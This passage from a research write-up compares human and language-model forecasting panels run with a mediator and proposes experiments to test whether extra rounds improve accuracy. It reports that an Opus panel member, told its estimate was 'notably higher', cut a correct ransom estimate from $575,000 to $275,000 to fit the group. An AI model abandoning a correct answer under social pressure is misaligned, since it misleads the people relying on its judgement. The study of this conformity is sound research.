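| Role | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Underlying model | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Most of the variety that came from roles disappeared after one summary. Differences between the models persisted, partly because each panel received feedback only from its own model. For a varied panel, mixing models should therefore come before adding roles. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, because the final spread is too narrow.

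Human experts also moved towards the group, but they mentioned the panel's average or other feedback in only 0.6% of their written reasons, compared with about half for Opus and 46% for GPT-5.1. Readers may therefore be unable to tell from a human panel's explanations who changed an answer to fit in.

One question came close to a hidden profile. The panel had to estimate the average ransom that victims pay. The briefing gave an average payment of $550,000 and said that 30% of victims pay, but the wording left it unclear whether to count victims who pay nothing. The intended answer was the average among those who pay. In each model's panel, four of the five members multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, while one started from the intended $550,000.

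After the mediator told the Opus panel that one expert's estimate was "notably higher", the member that had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. The member of the GPT-5.1 panel with the same reading kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably factored in the chance of payment, but it did so in the last round, when the others could no longer revise their answers. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every member of both panels gave a first estimate within 6% of $550,000. A facilitator following the IDEA protocol would have asked the outlier for its reasons before the second round, and might have found the ambiguity in the question.

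### Scoring first answers against final ones

A panel can test whether repeated rounds make it more accurate by keeping its first-round answers and scoring both those and its final answers on questions that resolve. It should compare the pooled answers, because individual scores can improve simply when forecasters move closer to one another. The Persuasion Tournament already has some data for this comparison. Its organisers could pool the forecasts people made before they joined their teams and score them on the same 38 resolved questions as the final forecasts.

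A better test would randomly assign panels to different second rounds. Some would only reconsider their answers, providing the control group that the reef study lacked. Others would see the group's estimates, its reasons, or both. If seeing the estimates alone made answers more alike but no more accurate, the experts would be conforming. If seeing the reasons improved the pooled answer, they would be learning from one another. Organisers could also give one member of each panel an important fact, then check whether it reached the others and changed their estimates.

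Such a test needs many questions. Suppose a second round lowers the pooled squared error by 0.01 on average, and the change has a standard deviation of 0.05 across questions. Researchers would need about 200 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Human reviewers could answer that many over several months by predicting the results of safety tests.

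Researchers could already run the experiment on language models. Lorenz and Fritz have benchmark questions with known answers and a working mediator, and all their reported runs together cost about $530. Adding a second round to the accuracy tests would show whether the mediator's summary makes the panel's average more accurate or only makes its members' answers more alike. The result wouldn't settle the question for human experts, who may respond differently to disagreement and may know things that aren't in any model's training data.
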